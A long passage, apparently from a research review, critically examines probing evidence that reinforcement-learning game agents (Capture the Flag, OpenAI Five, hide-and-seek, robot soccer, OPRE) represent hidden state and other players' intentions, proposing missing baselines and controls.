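Every player's screen shows its team, shield and flag status, so an agent can tell that its own flag has gone from the base without seeing who took it or remembering anything. The neuron that responds when the teammate has the opposing flag needs only slightly more information. With two players on each side, only the agent or its teammate can carry that flag, so if someone is carrying it and the agent isn't, the teammate is. The network had to learn to combine these two facts without labels for the result, but it could deduce the answer from public information without estimating how anyone behaves.

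A *saliency* analysis, which measures how much a neuron's activation would change if each pixel changed slightly, suggests that at least one neuron did use the on-screen information. Jaderberg and colleagues applied it to a neuron that encodes whether an opponent is holding a flag. At first the neuron was most sensitive to the pixels showing the opponent with the flag, and two steps later to those showing both opponents. Two steps after that, when the carrier had been tagged and the flag was back at its base, the neuron was most sensitive to the on-screen information. They show only one episode, and the method covers only the current image, not what the neuron draws from memory. Still, the result is a good reason not to count this neuron as a representation of something hidden.

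Rewards were another source of information. The agents did not receive the 13 game events directly, but the fast network takes the last reward as an input, and each event has a fixed value in an agent's table of internal rewards. When an opponent picks up the flag, the agent receives a specific negative reward one step later, even if the two are on opposite sides of the map. The only other events with negative values are an opponent capturing or returning a flag and the agent itself being tagged. An agent that remembered this reward until the next flag event could largely keep track of who holds which flag.

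The baseline received less information about game events because Quake's standard points are zero for seven of the 13, including those in which an opponent captures, picks up or returns a flag and those in which the teammate picks up or returns one. Part of the difference between 91% and 70% may therefore reflect the information each agent received rather than how well it had learned to use it.

| Fact | Where the agent could get it |
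|---|---|
| Which kind of room the agent is in | Colours on indoor maps: red and blue bases, grey rooms, yellow corridors |
| An opponent holds the agent's flag | Flag display; the penalty when an opponent picks it up |
| The teammate holds the opposing flag | Flag display, combined with whether the agent is carrying it; the reward when the teammate picks it up |
| Both flags are stray | Flag display, if it distinguishes dropped flags from carried ones; in part, the rewards for tags |
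| Where an unseen opponent is | Earlier sightings, recent tags, and how opponents usually move |

Only the last row calls for the kind of inference that an agent needs when an opponent turns a corner.

The preprint reports neither a probe on the raw observations nor an estimate of the Bayes ceiling. A linear probe on the pixels would be poor at recognising an opponent, who may appear anywhere in the image, but it could easily decode flag status from a display in a fixed position. If this probe also scored 91%, the agent's score would be no evidence of inference. Another test would be to blank out the display and withhold the reward input while the agent plays, then check which facts the original probes can still decode. A drop in accuracy would be hard to interpret, since the agent never trained without these inputs, but any fact the probes could still decode would have to come from another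 source.

### Training signals besides reward

No part of the agents' training used the probe's labels, so in that sense Jaderberg and colleagues are right to conclude that the game concepts emerged "purely through RL-based training". But all the agents also trained on two *auxiliary tasks*, extra objectives that help a network learn useful features, and these shaped the activations along with reward. In pixel control, the network learns which actions would change parts of the image. In reward prediction, it uses three observations to predict the reward that follows.

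Reward prediction matters most for claims about opponents because the internal rewards include penalties for an opponent picking up or capturing a flag. Predicting the reward therefore sometimes means predicting what an opponent is about to do. Half of the sequences in each training batch contained a non-zero reward, so the network trained on such events far more often than they occurred in play. The baseline had the same two tasks, but its reward came from Quake's points, which gave no penalty for an opponent's capture, so it had no equivalent training.

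Unlike the baseline, the full agent was also trained to predict part of its own internal state. Its slow network forecasts the random vector that the fast network will use over the next 5 to 20 steps (a third of a second to 1.3 seconds), and training penalises differences between the two. The agent still counts as model-free because it forecasts its own state and has no simulator of the game. But this objective encourages its activations to carry information that helps predict the near future. A plain recurrent agent trained only on reward might encode less of this information. The study doesn't measure the difference, because every network in the comparison was trained with auxiliary tasks.

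### Opponents out of sight, and the future

The five offsets run from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, so the questions about the future look only a short way ahead. Twenty frames last 1.3 seconds if a frame is one of the agent's steps, or a third of a second if it is one of the 60 images the game produces each second. Most facts stay the same over such short periods. If an opponent takes ten seconds to carry a flag home, then for 8.7 of those seconds the answer to "Will an opponent be holding our flag 1.3 seconds from now?" is the same as the answer for the present. A probe could therefore score well on the future question by reading the current flag status. The right baseline is a probe that receives the true present state of the game, and the results would show foresight only to the extent that a probe on the agent's activations beats it.

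One of the questions about the future that Jaderberg and colleagues quote, "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?", is about the agent itself. A network steering towards the base has to encode something about where it is going, and on indoor maps it can also see the base's colour ahead. A probe's success on this question reveals the agent's own plan, but not any other player's intent.

None of the results that Jaderberg and colleagues discuss in the text concerns the position of an opponent out of view. The nearest evidence about unseen parts of the game is about the map, and comes from the agent's external memory. They recorded where the agent had been standing when it stored the memories it later looked up most often, and compared this with looking up memories at random. Early in a game on a new map, the agent retrieved memories of its own recent path. Once it had found the entrances to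 the two bases, it mostly retrieved memories formed there. This shows useful memory for places the agent can no longer see, but since the entrances don't move, remembering them doesn't require estimating how something has moved in the meantime.

The agents' behaviour gives weak and mixed evidence about whether they represented their opponents. Only agents with the slow network learned to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. This looks like anticipation, but it could also be a habit they formed because waiting there had often worked, with no representation of who would return the flag or when. On the other hand, after six hours of play on one fixed map, two professional games testers had learned the agents' preferred routes and could win consistently by avoiding them. The agents were no longer learning by then, so this tells us little about what they represented within a single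 game, but they evidently did not work out during play that their opponents were avoiding them.

The more interesting test case may be the later agents described in the 2019 blog post, which were trained with a delay of 267 milliseconds to bring their reaction times closer to those of humans. The delay is four of the agent's steps, so these agents could not see the current position of any moving opponent, even one in plain view. They still made about as many tags as humans did, and strong human players won only 21% of their games against them. To hit a moving opponent, an agent with this delay has to estimate the opponent's current position from old images. It could do this by extending the opponent's recent motion in a straight line, which requires no knowledge of the opponent's goals. Comparing that straight-line estimate with the predictions of a probe trained on the opponent's true current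 position could show whether the activations held any further information.

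## Do agents represent what other players are going to do?

Predicting where an opponent will be in a minute takes some idea of what it is trying to do, since extending its path in a straight line is of little use. Two older studies looked for this kind of information. Matiisen and colleagues decoded which landmark an agent's teammates would end up at. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, decoded upcoming attacks by both teams in the video game Dota 2. Both recovered information about the future, but the landmark agents could have got much of it from their own plans, and OpenAI Five could have got it from knowing how it would play the other side.

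### Three agents and three landmarks

In the task that Matiisen and colleagues used, three agents move around a flat arena with three landmarks. Their shared reward is higher when every landmark has an agent close to it and lower when agents collide, so each agent should settle on a different landmark. During training, each agent has a second network that receives the observations and actions of all three agents and estimates how good that agent's action was. During play, an agent has only its own observation of 14 numbers, which give its velocity, its position, and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents.

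Those 14 numbers don't include the other agents' velocities, and the agents have no memory, so an agent can't tell which way a teammate is moving. Anything it represents about the teammate's destination must come from everyone's current positions.

After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers froze the agents and recorded another 4,000 episodes of 25 steps each. For every step, they trained a separate linear readout to predict which landmark a given agent would be covering at the end of the episode. Readouts from the first hidden layer were right about the other agents 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Their accuracy was above 33% at the first step and rose during the episode. Readouts from the second hidden layer and from the observation were less accurate, and readouts from the agent's chosen action were no better than guessing. Matiisen and colleagues published a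 journal version in 2022 with cross-validated readouts, whose accuracy was 55–80% from the first layer and close to chance from the observation.

It is tempting to conclude from the observation's low score that the network had worked something out. But a linear readout on coordinates can't compare distances. Suppose a teammate stands at b, and landmarks 1 and 2 are at l₁ and l₂. The teammate is closer to landmark 1 when

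2 b · (l₁ − l₂) > |l₁|² − |l₂|²

Every term here multiplies one coordinate by another, while a linear readout only adds coordinates with fixed weights. Rotating the whole scene by 180 degrees about the centre of the arena reverses the sign of every coordinate, and so of the readout's weighted sum, but the teammate is still closest to the same landmark. If a scene and its rotated copy are equally common, the best linear readout ignores the coordinates. A linear readout of the observation would therefore score near chance even at the last step, when a teammate may be on its landmark and the answer would be obvious to anyone looking at the arena.

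The first hidden layer is non-linear, so it might make distances partly readable even with random weights. The most important missing control is therefore a probe on an untrained network. Matiisen and colleagues suggest that the result at the first step may come from assuming that each agent goes to the closest landmark. A non-linear probe on the observation would show how much of that result the assumption could explain.

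The second hidden layer's lower score also matters because the agent computes its action from that layer. Matiisen and colleagues think this layer focuses on the policy and loses some information about teammates. They point out that an agent only needs to know whether its own landmark will be free, not which teammate goes where. This would also explain why accuracy stayed below 100% at the end of the episode, when the teammates had nearly finished moving.

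### Favourite landmarks

Under ordinary training, the agents divided up the landmarks largely by habit. The middle column of the table shows where each agent went in one training run, counting only the 48% of episodes that ended with exactly one agent at each landmark. The last column shows results from a test with substitute teammates.

| | Landmark covered with usual teammates (1 / 2 / 3) | Team success when only that landmark was free (1 / 2 / 3) |
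|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 74% / 25% / 1% | 65% / 42% / 3% |
| Agent 2 | 25% / 75% / 0% | 28% / 75% / 2% |
| Agent 3 | 1% / 0% / 99% | 5% / 2% / 78% |

A readout that ignored the activations and always predicted "landmark 3" for agent 3 would be right in 99% of these episodes. The best constant guesses for agents 1 and 2 would be right in 74% and 75%. All three figures are above the 50–70% that the researchers report as evidence of intention modelling.

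Matiisen and colleagues noticed this and based their main result on agents trained differently. They shuffled the order of the agents at the start of every episode, which changed where each agent's coordinates appeared in an observation. Neither the agents nor the readouts could then rely on a rule such as "the third agent goes to landmark 3". Shuffling removed most of the problem, but readouts from observations and actions still scored slightly above chance, which Matiisen and colleagues attribute in the journal version to remaining preferences. Always guessing the most common landmark would therefore probably have been right a little more than 33% of the time for these agents.

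### What the agent's own target gives away

Even with shuffling, an agent's own plan gives some information about its teammates. If the three agents always end at different landmarks, knowing one agent's target raises the chance of guessing another's from 1/3 to 1/2.

A readout may not recover the agent's own target perfectly. Suppose it gets the target right with probability q, then picks one of the other two landmarks at random. It will be right about a given teammate half the time when it has the agent's target right and a quarter of the time when it has it wrong, so its accuracy is

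q/2 + (1 − q)/4 = (1 + q)/4

This gives 50% when q is 1, and 45% when q is 0.8. (When q is 1/3, a pure guess, it gives 33%.)

The agent's own target can therefore raise the chance level by up to 17 points. That would account for all of the improvement over chance at the preprint's lowest accuracy of 50%, a little under half at 70%, and about a third at the journal version's peak of 80%. The true contribution may be smaller, because the agents don't always end at different landmarks. In the journal version, shuffled teams covered all three landmarks in only 43% of episodes.

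So the agent's plan alone can't explain the higher scores. But those scores come from late in the episode, when the teammates are already close to their landmarks and their positions make the answer nearly obvious. Early in the episode, when a correct prediction would be more impressive, the scores are close to what the agent's own target could explain.

To separate these explanations, a researcher could use only episodes in which the agent ended at, say, landmark 1, and have the readout choose between landmarks 2 and 3 for a given teammate. Chance accuracy would then be 50%, and knowing the agent's target wouldn't help. The readout should also be compared with a rule that assigns each teammate to the nearer of the two landmarks. If it beat both chance and this rule, it would have found information about the teammates beyond what the agent's plan and the nearest-landmark rule provide.

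During peer review of the journal version, one reviewer called the finding about intentions "a very big claim" and asked for more justification. Matiisen and colleagues added cross-validation and a significance test against 33%. These additions make it very unlikely that the scores were luck, but they don't address the 50% baseline that an agent's own target could provide.

### Teammates with fixed goals

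Matiisen and colleagues also replaced two of the three agents with scripted "Sheldon" agents, each of which always goes straight to its own landmark. The trained agent succeeds only if it takes the landmark that is left. Agent 3 succeeded 78% of the time when its favourite landmark was free, but only 5% and 2% of the time when it had to go to one of the other two (last column of the table). It had evidently learned to go to a particular landmark rather than to look for the free one.

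An agent that ignored its teammates completely could average at most 33% success over the three tests, because the fractions of episodes in which it ended at each of the three landmarks can't add up to more than 100%. This leaves aside the rare episodes in which two landmarks nearly coincide. The nine success rates in the table average exactly 33%. Over all training runs in the journal version, ordinary agents averaged 31% and shuffled agents 40%.

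The shuffled agents' 40% is more than an agent could achieve by ignoring its teammates, so their destinations must have depended on their teammates to some extent. Unlike a readout, this is evidence that the agents used information about the others. It is still weak evidence that they represented their teammates' intentions, because an agent could reach 40% by avoiding landmarks that are already occupied.

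The two scripted teammates would be even more useful for probing, because a researcher could swap their landmarks between episodes without changing the free landmark or the trained agent's correct plan. If a readout then predicted early on which teammate was going where, it would have to be using information other than that plan.

### Forecasts in OpenAI Five

Dota 2 requires much longer forecasts. Two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's bases and the towers that defend them, in games that last about 40 minutes. Players can't see everything the enemy is doing. OpenAI Five controlled each of its five characters with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and trained by self-play against current or past versions of itself. OpenAI Five had no separate component for plans. Raiman and colleagues reasoned that any long-term plan would have to appear in the recurrent state, since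 little else could keep the agent's actions consistent over long periods.

They trained decoders on this state to predict events such as the agent's team destroying a tower or the enemy team destroying one of its buildings. The label for each frame t is

y_t = max(γ · y_{t+1}, x_t)

where x_t is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise. We can read the rule backwards from the event. The label is 1 just before a building falls, γ one frame earlier, γ² the frame before that, and so on. Taking the maximum means that the label tracks the nearest event and doesn't add up several distant ones. With γ = 1 − 1/900, and assuming that a frame is one of the agent's steps (about 7.5 a second), the label is about 0.78 when the building will fall in 30 seconds and 0.47 when it will fall in 90.

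OpenAI Five trained on 34-second slices of play, so a building might fall after a slice had ended. The recursion also let the researchers fill in the missing label at the end of each slice with the decoder's current prediction. If that prediction is 0.6 and no building falls within the slice, the label at the start of the slice, 256 steps earlier, is about 0.45. Reinforcement learning trains value estimates on their own later predictions in the same way.

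Raiman and colleagues chose the threshold for a "yes" using 4,000 self-play games, then tested the decoders on another 1,000. They measured recall, the share of real events that a decoder predicted, and F1, which combines recall with the share of "yes" predictions that were correct. Forecasts of the agent's own team destroying buildings peaked by version 10,000 of the network. Forecasts of the enemy doing so kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. Raiman and colleagues conclude that OpenAI Five planned its objectives 30–90 seconds ahead.

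The decoders were small non-linear networks, which can compute more from their inputs than a linear probe can. This capacity alone can't explain the improvement over training, because every version of the agent had the same kind of decoder. But Raiman and colleagues do not say whether they tested every version's decoder on the same 1,000 games, and if later versions attacked in a more orderly way, their attacks may have been easier to predict. Raiman and colleagues also did not train a decoder directly on the observations. Such a decoder could learn from the labels that a damaged tower with enemies approaching is likely to fall soon.

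The 30–90 second horizon comes partly from a plot of the earliest moment at which a decoder correctly predicted each event. This measure can overstate how early the decoder predicts events, because some false alarms will happen to come before real attacks. A decoder that raised alarms at random in 3% of seconds would have an 84% chance of at least one "early prediction" between 90 and 30 seconds before an attack. The F1 scores partly account for this, since false alarms lower them. The share of events predicted at exactly 60 seconds, with the false-alarm rate held fixed, would be easier to interpret.

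The enemy forecasts can also reflect the agent's own plan. If the whole team heads out to attack one side of the map, the enemy can act more freely on the other, so a decoder that detects the agent's plan will do better than chance at predicting the enemy's next target.

### An opponent that shares the agent's policy

In the 1,000 test games, OpenAI Five played against a version of itself. If OpenAI Five would attack the middle tower when playing the enemy's side, the enemy will probably do the same. The agent can therefore use its knowledge of its own policy to predict what the enemy will do, even if it has learned nothing about how other opponents behave.

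Some designers have used this shortcut deliberately. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Raileanu and colleagues in which an agent uses its own policy to infer another agent's goal. For each possible goal, the agent calculates how likely it would have been to take the observed actions itself, then picks the goal that makes them most likely. OpenAI Five had no such procedure built in, but self-play favored learning something equivalent.

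To predict an opponent this way, the agent still has to estimate where the enemy's characters are and what they can see, and much of this is hidden. That may be why the enemy forecasts took much longer to reach their best than the forecasts of the agent's own attacks. In self-play, each attack by one team is an attack on the other, so both sets of forecasts cover the same kind of event. Much of the difference between them should therefore come from what the agent knows about each side.

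We can't use self-play games to tell whether an agent has modelled its opponent or itself, because the two policies are nearly the same. We need opponents that act differently in the same position. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, using Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup together. They trained a population of agents separately by self-play and compared what the agents did when a cook holding an onion stood just below a pot, facing left. Some agents preferred to move left, and others to move up or use the pot. An agent that assumed its partner would act as it does would be wrong about every partner with a different preference.

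Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) designed a signalling game for *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions. Bob sees the action, guesses the number, and then learns whether he was right. Each pair that trains together develops a private *convention*, which gives the actions meanings that are not in the rules. How well a probe on Bob's activations can recover Alice's number therefore depends entirely on his partner. If Bob has learned his partner's convention perfectly, a probe could recover the number every time, but with a new Alice and all 24 possible conventions equally likely, no probe could exceed 25% accuracy in the first round. Ni and colleagues found that a single agent trained with many partners adapted less well as the pool of partners grew, and settled on one general strategy,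 even though such training should teach it to work out each partner's convention during play.

In April 2019, OpenAI Five played two games against very different opponents, the human world champions OG. Raiman and colleagues show only individual examples of the decoders' forecasts from those games, mostly about the agent's own plans. In one, the decoders forecast an attack on a tower in the enemy base until an enemy character arrives to defend it. A larger set of games against humans would make a good test of self-prediction. If decoders refitted to those games forecast human attacks about as well as they forecast attacks by a copy of the agent, the activations would have to contain information that doesn't depend on a shared policy. If they did worse, the reason might be that humans are harder to predict, so the comparison would also need a separate network trained to predict human attacks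 from the same observations.

### Simulated football

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) compares agents' recurrent state with their observations, a comparison missing for OpenAI Five, but only for information about the present state of the game. The researchers trained simulated humanoids to play two against two, then fitted linear classifiers separately to the players' recurrent state and to five consecutive observations joined together. Five observations show how everyone is moving, which makes them a fairer baseline than a single one. Classifiers using the recurrent state were better at identifying whether a teammate was closest to the ball, but those using the observations were better at identifying whether a teammate had fallen over, perhaps because this mattered less to the agent's behaviour.

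They also used the recurrent state to predict future features of the game, and found that accuracy rose with playing strength, both among five agents of different strengths and across four training methods. This could mean that better players anticipate more. But the accuracy is an average over many features, including whether the agent's own kick leads to a goal, and stronger players may also produce more predictable games. (A network can carry future moves when nothing is hidden at all, as probes on chess networks will show.)

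A separate experiment measured how much an agent's actions depended on the ball and the other players. The researchers moved one object to a random place on the pitch and calculated how much the agent's action probabilities changed. After about five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times the effect of moving the teammate and 700 times the effect of moving either opponent. By the end of training, these ratios had fallen to less than 5 for the teammate and about 10 for an opponent. The agents had learned to take opponents into account, but they could do so by reacting to where opponents were, without predicting where they would go.

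### Recent work on partners

Since 2025, researchers have tested agents with a wider range of partners, mostly in cooperative games. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained a plain recurrent agent in Overcooked with partners that differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The agent could tell its partner which of the two jobs to do. The partner's speed is a lasting ability, not an intent, but an agent needs to know it to predict how soon the partner will finish a job.

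Linear probes on the agent's recurrent state could not recover the partner's speeds at the start of an episode, but became more accurate as the episode went on. Probes were less accurate on an agent that had trained with only one partner, and least accurate on one that had trained with many partners but couldn't assign jobs. The researchers conclude that agents learn to represent their partners when this helps them influence what the partners do. When they made the agent itself much faster, it learned a policy that didn't depend on its partner.

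The comparison between agents is better evidence than the rise in accuracy. A fast partner moves more often, so a record of recent observations reveals its speed. The researchers gave their baseline probe random numbers instead of such a record or the state of an untrained network. The agent trained with one partner had no reason to learn about differences in speed, so its score gives a rough idea of how much the probe can recover without that learning. The result for the agent that couldn't assign jobs is less clear, because its partner switched jobs halfway through the episode. Until then, the agent could observe the partner's speed at only one job, which lowered the best possible score. The researchers also split the probe's data by random seed, with the same partners in training and test, so the probe could have learned to recognise individual partners.

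In another experiment by Mon-Williams and colleagues, "blind" agents observed only their own square, position, orientation and what they were holding, and had to infer from this how often their partner acted at random. Those trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents with no memory. This suggests that the agents trained with varied partners used memory to adapt, but the paper reports no probe scores for them, so we don't know what they remembered.

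Most other recent work on intent trains the agent to predict it. Zhang and colleagues added an objective to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on the partner's next action. The agent predicted an AI partner's movement well above chance, and removing the objective made it coordinate less well with new partners. Ni and colleagues trained a separate network on labels such as "intends to pick up an onion". *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) predicts a partner's intention when the agent can see only a 5 × 5 area of the kitchen. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026) trains a predictor of where an opponent is heading, using where it later went as the label. We can't learn from these systems whether reward alone would have produced the same information. A predictor trained on the agent's full history could still provide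 an approximate upper bound on what probes could recover.

The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* comes closest to repeating the landmark study with memory and a goal that is actually hidden. Two agents start at the bottom of a 9 × 7 grid and must each reach a goal at the end of one of three corridors. Each agent knows its own goal and never observes its partner's. This improves on the landmark study's labels, because the partner has its goal from the start, whatever happens later. A linear probe on one agent's recurrent state scored 0.344 for the partner's corridor at the first step, about the same as guessing, and 0.903 by the fifth. (The score is F1, averaged over the three corridors.)

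The low score at the start suggests that the agent's own goal didn't reveal the partner's, although information about the agent's goal may not yet have reached the part of the network that the probe read. But by the fifth step, the partner may be in its corridor or about to enter it. A probe trained only on the partner's current position might then predict the partner's goal just as well, but the post doesn't report this comparison.

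The author is mainly concerned that both agents used the same network weights, which might have made the partner's goal decodable without any inference from observation. Shared weights can't reveal the goal directly, since they are the same whatever goal the partner has. But they do make it easy for an agent to predict its partner from its own behavior, because both would head for the left corridor in exactly the same way. The author plans to train the agents separately next. It would also help to include partners that take a misleading first step, so that their position at step five no longer reveals their goal.

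## What do hide-and-seek agents retain about opponents and objects out of sight?

Hide-and-seek rewards agents for remembering where others were, but most of the evidence about OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents doesn't concern opponents. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, studied the agents by watching them play and by training them further on new tasks. One of those tasks, which was about boxes, came very close to a probe. There seems to be no published probe of these agents for an opponent's position. *AgentGarten* (2026) returned to the game with agents built on large pretrained models and describes the tool use they learned from first-person images. Better evidence about unseen opponents comes from robots that use a camera to play football.

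### The game and the policy

One to three hiders try to stay out of the seekers' sight in an arena with random walls, boxes and ramps. All players can move the boxes and ramps and lock them in place. An episode lasts 240 steps, and the seekers can't move for the first 96. After that, the hiders receive +1 at each step when all of them are hidden and −1 when a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite.

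The hide-and-seek agents receive the positions and velocities of objects and players, whereas the Capture the Flag agents work from pixels. The policy masks anything behind an obstacle or outside a 135-degree cone in front of the agent. Thirty range sensors also measure distances in all directions. These could register a nearby opponent behind the agent, so a probe for hidden opponents would need a baseline that includes the sensor readings.

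The policy's memory is an LSTM with 256 units. Training sends error signals back through only 10 steps at a time, so it never directly links what the LSTM stores now to a decision 50 steps later. An agent can still learn to remember for longer than 10 steps by preserving information over one short stretch after another.

The agents developed six strategies in turn. First, seekers learned to chase hiders, and hiders learned to run away. Hiders then built shelters from boxes, seekers used ramps to climb in, and hiders locked the ramps away. Finally, seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, and hiders learned to lock the boxes too. These strategies depend on what opponents can do, but not on where any particular opponent is. For example, a hider in a closed shelter is safe wherever the seekers are.

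### A value network that sees everything

During training, a separate value network estimates future reward from the full state of the game, including everything masked from the policy. A probe could easily recover a hidden seeker's position from this network, but that would not be evidence of inference, because the position is one of the network's inputs. The value network also plays no part in choosing actions once training is over.

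It does affect what the policy learns. Training adjusts the policy using differences of the form

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward, V is the value estimate, s_t is the full state and γ slightly discounts the future. If a hider steps towards a seeker it can't see, V may fall at once, and training makes that step less likely in similar circumstances. The policy still has only its own history to go on, but it gets a clearer training signal than it would from a value network with the same restricted view. When Baker and colleagues restricted the value network in this way, the agents never got beyond using ramps with the same computing budget.

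This design also removes one reason to expect a full posterior in the policy's memory. The network that predicts reward receives the hidden facts as input, so the policy only needs to retain what affects its choice of action.

### Five transfer tests

Baker and colleagues proposed five transfer tests to measure what the agents had learned. They compared networks trained on hide-and-seek with networks that started from random weights and with networks trained by count-based exploration, a form of *intrinsic motivation* in which the agent rewards itself for reaching situations it has rarely met. All five involve a single agent, so they can't show what it represents about opponents.

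| Task | What the agent must do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear to the left or right, then predict how many went left | Slightly worse than count-based exploration |
| Lock and return | Find and lock a box in an arena of six rooms, then go back to the start | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential lock | Discover the required order for locking four boxes, and lock them | Slightly better than both baselines |
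| Construction from blueprint | Place boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as random weights, but slightly slower learning |

The lock-and-return and sequential-lock tests both require memory. On lock-and-return, performance rose with each of the six strategies, and networks from the last phase did 20% better than those from the first. Hide-and-seek had evidently taught the agents something useful for navigation or memory. But the networks kept learning during these tests, so the scores partly measure how quickly the networks learned to remember the right things. Remembering a starting point is also easier than tracking an opponent, because the starting point doesn't move.

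Baker and colleagues describe the differences from the baselines as "not drastic". They suspect that the agents' skills are *entangled*, meaning that the network mixes them together so that one is hard to reuse on its own. On this view, hide-and-seek training helps when a task can reuse learned features, but not when it needs a whole skill. This could explain why agents that had built shelters for millions of games had no advantage in building one around a cylinder. But the tests don't measure entanglement directly, and enclosing a cylinder may require different movements from enclosing oneself.

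### Counting boxes behind a wall

To test object counting, Baker and colleagues froze the policy and held the agent in place while each of six boxes moved left or right at random and disappeared behind a wall. They then trained a small non-linear classifier on the LSTM's state long after the boxes had disappeared to predict how many had moved left. They also trained the same classifier on a frozen network with random weights. This is a probe with an untrained control, although they present it as a transfer test.

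If each box is equally likely to go either way, always answering "three" is right 31% of the time. A network that retained where five boxes went but not the sixth would be right only 50% of the time. An agent that saw every box leave could in principle score 100% by keeping a running count, without representing where any box was behind the wall.

Networks from the first phase, when agents had learned only to run and chase, did much better than all the baselines. Later networks lost this advantage, so better play did not bring better memory for hidden objects. Baker and colleagues conjecture that counting depends on something only loosely related to skills such as navigation and tool use. Another possibility is that tracking moving things matters more in a simple chase than when hiders spend the game in shelters.

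Memory for hidden objects was also limited in two other experiments. In the task from *Towards mental time travel* where objects sink back into closed boxes, agents with an ordinary LSTM failed to learn even the version with no delays. *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay* (2019) trained agents to hide an object and look for it. In one test, the seeker saw an object and was then made to turn away. The object vanished, and the seeker took four more steps. It turned back towards where the object had been more often than a control agent, but the difference in log-odds was only 0.08, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 52%. The test measured only behaviour, so the seeker may have remembered more than its turning showed.

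### A hider without memory

In *Visual Hide and Seek*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) probed a different agent, a hider that sees only the current first-person image and flees from a scripted seeker. They used logistic regression on the network's features to predict whether the hider was visible to the seeker. When the seeker searched at random, the probe was right 94.6% of the time, compared with 64.9% for a probe on an untrained network.

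The hider can work out much of this from the image when the seeker is in view, because it can see which way the seeker is facing. Without memory, it can't keep track of a seeker that has moved out of view. Chen and colleagues attribute many of its failures to this limitation.

The results also suggest that an agent may represent less about an opponent when it can manage without the information. Among hiders given an extra reward for staying unseen, probes scored 94.9% for those with normal speed but only 63.2% for those that could accelerate, close to the 60.0% scored for untrained hiders of the latter type. The faster hiders survived longer, but they also moved around differently, so the two probes' test images may have differed in difficulty.

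### Footballers that lose sight of the ball

In *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) probed agents that have both a restricted view and a memory. The agents control small humanoid robots that play one-against-one football. The policy receives 40-by-30-pixel images from a camera on the robot's head, plus readings from its joints and motion sensors, and its memory is an LSTM with 64 units. As in hide-and-seek, only the value network received hidden information during training, in this case the true positions of the ball and opponent.

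Tirumala and colleagues froze the policy and trained linear layers to predict where the robot, the ball and the opponent were. Each prediction was a weighted sum of bell-shaped probability curves, so the probe could spread its prediction over several places when the location was uncertain. The probe still located the ball accurately after the robot had kicked it out of view, in simulation and on a real robot. Predictions for the opponent were less accurate, but the researchers report that a similar ability to track it emerged.

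The policy's memory very probably contributed to these predictions, since the ball was out of the camera's view. But a rolling ball is fairly easy to predict from its last position and velocity. The robot also turns its head to follow the ball, so the angle of its neck may partly reveal the ball's direction. An opponent can stop or turn while out of view, which lowers the best possible score for predicting its position, so the weaker result for opponents doesn't show that the policy remembers them less well.

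The evidence consists of example heatmaps, without average errors or a comparison with an untrained network. A useful baseline would estimate motion along a straight line, as suggested for the delayed Capture the Flag agents, but with the robot's joint angles as an extra input.

### Scouting an opponent

Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *OPtions as REsponses*, built an agent called OPRE with an explicit place for information about opponents. In one of its games, two players collect rocks, papers and scissors on a grid. The game ends when one player tags the other, and the rules of rock-paper-scissors, applied to their collections, decide the reward. Each player sees only a 4 × 4 area, but can use which items are missing to work out what the opponent has been collecting.

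OPRE chooses its actions with

μ(a | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · η(a | x, z),

where x is its own history and z is one of 16 categories, each with its own policy η. The distribution p says how much weight each category's policy gets. During training, a second distribution, q, assigns weights to the same categories using the opponent's observations, which OPRE can't see during play. Training pulls p towards q. Hidden information therefore provides a direct target for p, whereas in hide-and-seek it affects the policy only through the value estimates.

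Vezhnevets and colleagues read p directly, so they didn't need a probe. They plotted it for one game against an opponent that collects rocks. OPRE crosses the grid and looks at the area where the rocks were, and p changes sharply. OPRE then collects paper and tags the opponent. The change in p looks like a response to what OPRE saw, but p might also have changed because OPRE had reached the far side of the grid. Repeating the same trip against opponents that collect paper or scissors would distinguish the two explanations.

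The researchers also forced OPRE to use a single category for whole games. Some categories made it collect a particular resource, while others made it watch or tag the opponent. This causal intervention shows that the categories control behaviour, but not how accurately p reflects the opponent's collection.

After self-play, OPRE did much better than standard agents against unfamiliar opponents that each specialised in one resource. A standard agent also trained to predict what its opponents had collected still fell well short of OPRE. Training an agent to predict hidden information was therefore not enough to make it respond well to new opponents.

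An opponent model can also help an agent during training even if the agent doesn't need its predictions during play. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* tested this by replacing the predicted map of the opponent's destination with zeros after training. The agent kept its advantage on a map with densely placed food, which suggests that the model had mainly stabilized training. On a sparser map, the agent relied on the predictions during play, but less so when it could see further.

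### Food that a dominant agent can see

*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) measured behaviour and decoded internal state. The task imitates experiments in which subordinate chimpanzees took advantage of food that a dominant chimpanzee couldn't see. A learning agent receives +1,000 for eating food outside the dominant agent's field of view and −1,000 for eating food inside it. The dominant agent doesn't learn.

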